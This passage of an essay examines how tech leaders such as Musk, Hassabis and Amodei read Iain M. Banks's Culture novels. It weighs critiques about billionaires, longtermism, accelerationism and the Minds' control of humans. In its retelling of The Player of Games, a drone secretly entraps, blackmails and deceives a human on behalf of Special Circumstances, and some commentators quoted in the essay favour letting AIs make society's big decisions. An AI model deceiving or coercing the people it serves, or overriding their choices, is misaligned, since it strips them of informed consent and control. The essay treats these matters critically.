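Two days after Musk's tweet, Stuart Kelly asked in the *Guardian* whether Musk had read any of the books. In *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks*, Carroll (2025) allows that he may have, but suspects that he never looked closely at how the Culture works. Its people change sex and think nothing of it, whereas Musk has become a reactionary on gender. They have no use for money, and have an old saying that "money is a sign of poverty". The villain of *Surface Detail* (2010), Joiler Veppers, is an extremely rich man who rapes, tortures and enslaves people. Carroll says his complaint isn't partisan, since he enjoys many writers whose politics he dislikes.

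Grady calls Banks an odd choice for billionaires because he was a socialist who hated the super-rich. In *Elon Musk is building a sci-fi world*, the historian Jill Lepore (2021) had already called it weird that Musk's extravagant capitalism drew on stories that indict capitalism.

Musk probably has read them, though. Boucher and McAvan list a 2019 post in which he recommended *Surface Detail*, so he has presumably read about Veppers and was not put off. Walter (2026), in *Why Elon Musk can never understand Iain M. Banks*, thinks that Musk's class, as well as his money, keeps him from seeing part of what the Culture is. Schiller, in *The Culture War*, suggests more simply that Musk and Bezos may see themselves in Banks's trillions of idle sophisticates because they already live much as Culture citizens do, with every whim met.

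The free-market Adam Smith Institute argues in *It's not Elon Musk with the misunderstanding here* that Musk's critics are the ones who misunderstand. Marx thought communism would become possible only after capitalism had made goods abundant, so in the Institute's view, entrepreneurs who make capitalism more productive are bringing the Culture closer. This is a fair reading of half of Marx, but he also expected workers to take the factories away from their owners, and greater productivity won't do that by itself. It could just as easily lead to a world as rich as the Culture in which Musk and Bezos still own everything.

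The critic Alan Jacobs offers a better reading in The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, written in about 2009 and not as an answer to these critics. Jacobs thinks the Culture's philosophy is liberalism on the largest possible scale. Its people may live wherever and however they like, and it wants everyone else to have the same good life, whether or not they asked for it. He calls the Culture "neoconservatism on the greatest imaginable scale" and compares its foreign policy to George W. Bush's wish to spread American democracy by force, though Banks despised Bush.

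Raven (2026), in *cultural critique commencing*, argues that left-wing fans and free-market technology magnates can both hold up the Culture as a model because both groups are much closer to the liberal centre, and to each other, than they would like to believe. He had puzzled over this for years before finding an answer with the help of Jacobs's essay, which he is using as a guide as he begins rereading all of Banks's science fiction.

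This explains some admirers better than others. Musk is a poor example of a secret centrist, since he was deeply involved in Donald Trump's politics by 2025. The label "liberal" also suits the Culture's personal freedoms better than its economy, because liberals have usually defended private property, which the Culture hardly has.

Hassabis fits Raven's explanation far better. He wants the benefits of AI shared fairly, worries about the survival of democratic values and has proposed a regulator, all of which are ordinary liberal positions. He hasn't called himself an anarchist or a socialist, so he isn't claiming politics he doesn't practise. He hasn't explained how his praise for a world without owners fits with his work for a very large company, but that doesn't show that he misread the books.

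### Wrong now, paradise later

Boucher and McAvan agree that the billionaires misread Banks, but they focus more on how the billionaires benefit from the misreading. They think it helps people who are causing disruption today to believe, and to tell everyone else, that a wonderful future will make up for the disruption.

Their argument starts with an outlook they find throughout the technology industry, which mixes free-market libertarianism, bohemian manners and faith in machines. Its latest form includes longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in what we do now. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that 10⁵⁸ digital people might one day exist. About 10¹⁰ people will be alive on Earth in the middle of this century, or one for every 10⁴⁸ of those digital people. Anyone who simply adds up lives will therefore find that everybody now living counts for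 practically nothing.

Boucher and McAvan turn to accelerationism to explain who would act on such a calculation. They describe it as the belief that an elite which has worked out where history is going should push it there faster, without waiting for voters to agree. The means is AI, which its developers expect to bring lost jobs and social upheaval first and abundance from superintelligence later. The promise of abundance makes the earlier harm look like a necessary sacrifice. Boucher and McAvan doubt that machines will permanently replace mental work, but they expect machines to make it much cheaper and to move wealth from workers to owners.

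Banks's novels make the second stage look delightful, but Special Circumstances also offers a model for behaving badly in the meantime. Boucher and McAvan compare it to the "state of exception" described by Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who joined the Nazi party. For Schmitt, the real ruler is whoever can declare an emergency and suspend the law. Special Circumstances breaks the Culture's rules to protect and spread its values, and an admirer who misses Banks's irony might conclude that clever people with good aims are entitled to do the same.

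Banks openly acknowledges the problem in the novels. Jacobs points to a conversation in *Use of Weapons* (1990) between the agent Diziet Sma and her new recruit, Zakalwe, who is suspicious because everyone has told him that Special Circumstances does good work. Sma says it deals in "the moral equivalent of black holes", where the usual rules of right and wrong break down. Zakalwe says some people might call this a good excuse for bad behaviour. She admits they might be right, but says the Culture at least needs an excuse, when so many people need none.

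Jacobs sees the Culture as a case of liberal conscience soothing itself. He likens Special Circumstances to the closet in Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", about a perfect city whose happiness depends on keeping one suffering child locked in it. The comparison is only partly right, because the Orbitals would still provide food, houses and concerts if Special Circumstances closed. The suffering of its victims instead supports the citizens' belief that their pleasant lives do some good in the galaxy.

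Jacobs gives a more disturbing example from the end of *Look to Windward*. The Culture sends an artificial assassin after a Chelgrian who had plotted against it, and she tortures him to death where nobody will ever find out, so his death can't deter anyone else. Sma's excuse doesn't apply here, since an agency that needs a reason to be cruel should stop when it no longer has one.

The novels can supply the excuse that Boucher and McAvan describe, but there is little evidence that technology leaders have used it. Boucher and McAvan build their case mainly on Musk, the investor Peter Thiel and Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who wants to replace democracy with a sovereign. By their own account, Thiel prefers Asimov, Heinlein and Tolkien, and they quote nothing from Yarvin about Banks. Musk did name his family office Excession, after the mysterious superior object in Banks's novel. They infer that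 he sees himself as an intellect beyond ordinary morality, but he may just have liked the name. They quote no technology leader citing Special Circumstances with approval. They also say that science fiction's influence on these men is not "strictly determinative", and that the novels are more like ready-made stories that people use when they want to justify themselves.

Very little of this describes Hassabis. The benefits he talks about, such as cures and cheap energy, are mostly for people alive now or their children, so he doesn't need to weigh them against 10⁵⁸ future digital people. He also wishes that AGI had arrived ten years later, which an accelerationist would hardly want.

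The lapse of Google's promise to keep DeepMind's technology away from the military is the nearest thing to a state of exception in Hassabis's career. When it happened, he said that the world had become more dangerous. He was arguing from special circumstances in the ordinary sense of the words, but he did so publicly and under his own name, which Sma's colleagues in the Culture's Special Circumstances would not have done.

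*No, the People Who Are Building AI Don't Know*, The Wire's review of Mallaby's book, makes a more damaging point without relying on a novel. It lists a series of failed attempts to govern AI, including the independent panel that reviewed DeepMind's health work and Hassabis's own hope for a shared laboratory like CERN. He has wanted outside checks for years and has kept building AI while they failed. If the promise of a better future helps make that seem acceptable to him, Boucher and McAvan's criticism applies to him too, but they would have to show this from his decisions.

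### Who is playing whom?

The third complaint is about the Culture itself. A writer on the blog Boris the Brave argues in *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* (2025) that its citizens are suspiciously alike. There are trillions of them, from several species, yet they produce no dangerous cults and apparently no sociopaths, and hardly anyone wants a large family. Any of them could raise an army of clones, so somebody should have tried. The writer concludes that the Minds control the population, probably by altering its genes and perhaps by very subtle propaganda.

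The blogger is also critical of the Minds. They destroy the rare Mind that turns violent, so they evidently haven't found a way to guarantee one another's values. The blogger thinks that the older Minds keep their position through strength and monitoring, that the values of the first Minds have become permanent, and that humans are closer to pets than to independent agents. The last conclusion isn't outlandish, since Banks himself used the word "pets" when describing life on starships.

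The post deserves some caution. The blogger reads novels against their intended meaning as a hobby and, when a reader asked about a ship in the post, admitted that an AI had made the ship up. Another reader pointed out that in *Look to Windward* two groups argue for centuries over a cable-car system. The Culture also let a large minority leave over the Idiran war, which would be odd for a controlling power. Banks didn't mean to write a dystopia, and *The Culture of 'The Culture'*, Norman's doctoral thesis on the series, treats the Culture as Banks's "personal utopia".

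*The Player of Games* is much stronger evidence for the blogger's side. Special Circumstances invites its hero, the bored champion Jernau Morat Gurgeh, on a long journey without telling him the purpose. While he hesitates, the drone Mawhrin-Skel, supposedly expelled from Special Circumstances for its unstable personality, tempts him to cheat to achieve a perfect win that nobody has ever managed. He cheats and still misses the perfect win, but the drone has recorded him and threatens to expose him unless he accepts the invitation and gets the drone reinstated.

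Gurgeh travels for two years to the Empire of Azad, which ranks its people by their skill at a game, also called Azad. The game is so complex that players reveal their political philosophy in how they play. About 12,000 of them enter the main tournament and the winner becomes emperor. With a fussy drone called Flere-Imsaho as his companion, Gurgeh beats opponents who gang up on him and one who has staked castration on the result. In the final he is beating the Emperor when the Emperor's men let a wildfire into the castle. The Emperor tries to kill him, Flere-Imsaho deflects the shot, and it kills the Emperor instead. (Boucher and McAvan mistakenly have a Grand Marshal fire it.)

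Flere-Imsaho then tells Gurgeh that he was a pawn in a plan to bring down the empire, which collapses. In the last lines, the narrator turns out to be Flere-Imsaho, who had earlier blackmailed Gurgeh as Mawhrin-Skel. Gurgeh trusted Flere-Imsaho to protect him and never learns that the two were the same machine.

The plan may well have been right. Azad was savage, and as one of the blogger's readers observed, conquering it would probably have killed far more people. But Gurgeh was a citizen, and Special Circumstances could have told him the truth and asked him to go. His treatment seems to contradict Banks's claim that nobody in the Culture is exploited.

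The machines also influence how Gurgeh thinks. The Minds designed Marain, the Culture's language, to shape how its speakers think. After Gurgeh has spoken the empire's language for a long time, Flere-Imsaho notices that his personality is changing and gets him to speak Marain again. Jacobs points out that Gurgeh starts to play Azad "as the Culture" only after this, spreading power across the board instead of stacking it in a hierarchy.

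Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, draws a happier lesson from the same book at the end of his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Gurgeh wins a game designed by a ruthless society, and Amodei concludes that the Culture's values are a winning strategy. In a passage that MetaFilter's *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right* (2024) reproduces, he says these values win because they are "the sum of a million small decisions that have clear moral force". Boucher and McAvan attribute a different reason to him, that the Culture uses AI to cut short competition and violence, but his passage is about human feelings for fairness and cooperation.

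Amodei is right that Gurgeh wins the game by playing as the Culture. But a machine made the small decisions that put him at the board, and they included entrapment and blackmail. A reader could just as well conclude that generous values win when someone less scrupulous protects them. Continuations' *Machina Deus* describes Amodei's essay as showing a deep longing to submit to gods, and mentions its closing paragraphs on the Culture. That description fits the novel better than it fits Amodei's argument, which relies on what people already feel.

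Some admirers accept that humans lose control in the Culture. The blogger at Educating Silicon writes that the Culture is by far the most common answer to what a good future with AI looks like, and that AIs make the big decisions in it while life "still manages to be pretty great". One reader of the dystopia post argues that humans would probably ruin themselves if they kept the final say. He says that if he had to play Garry Kasparov with his life at stake, he would let Stockfish, a chess program, choose the moves. Another reader replies that if the best we can hope for is to become beloved house pets, perhaps we should think carefully before building AGI.

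The chess example is valid but limited. I would be a fool to overrule Stockfish in a game against Kasparov, but the goal of that game is already fixed. A government also has to decide what to aim for, and people disagree about that and have no score to settle the matter. Gurgeh is better at games than any human he meets, but this doesn't help him, because somebody else has decided what the game is for.

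This complaint applies to Hassabis more directly than the others because it depends only on his having called the Culture the best picture of life after AGI, not on his politics or motives. People in the Culture are comfortable and free in most of the ways they notice, but they aren't really in charge. Hassabis's plan to build AI as a tool first is a sensible precaution against ending up like Gurgeh.

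Such a tool might not remain one for long. According to the headline to Knowles (2026), a review of Mallaby's book in *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, Hassabis hopes to build a machine that could take the place in the cosmos people once gave to an all-powerful god. One of Banks's Minds describes its own kind as "close to gods, and on the far side", and nobody in the novels would call it a tool.
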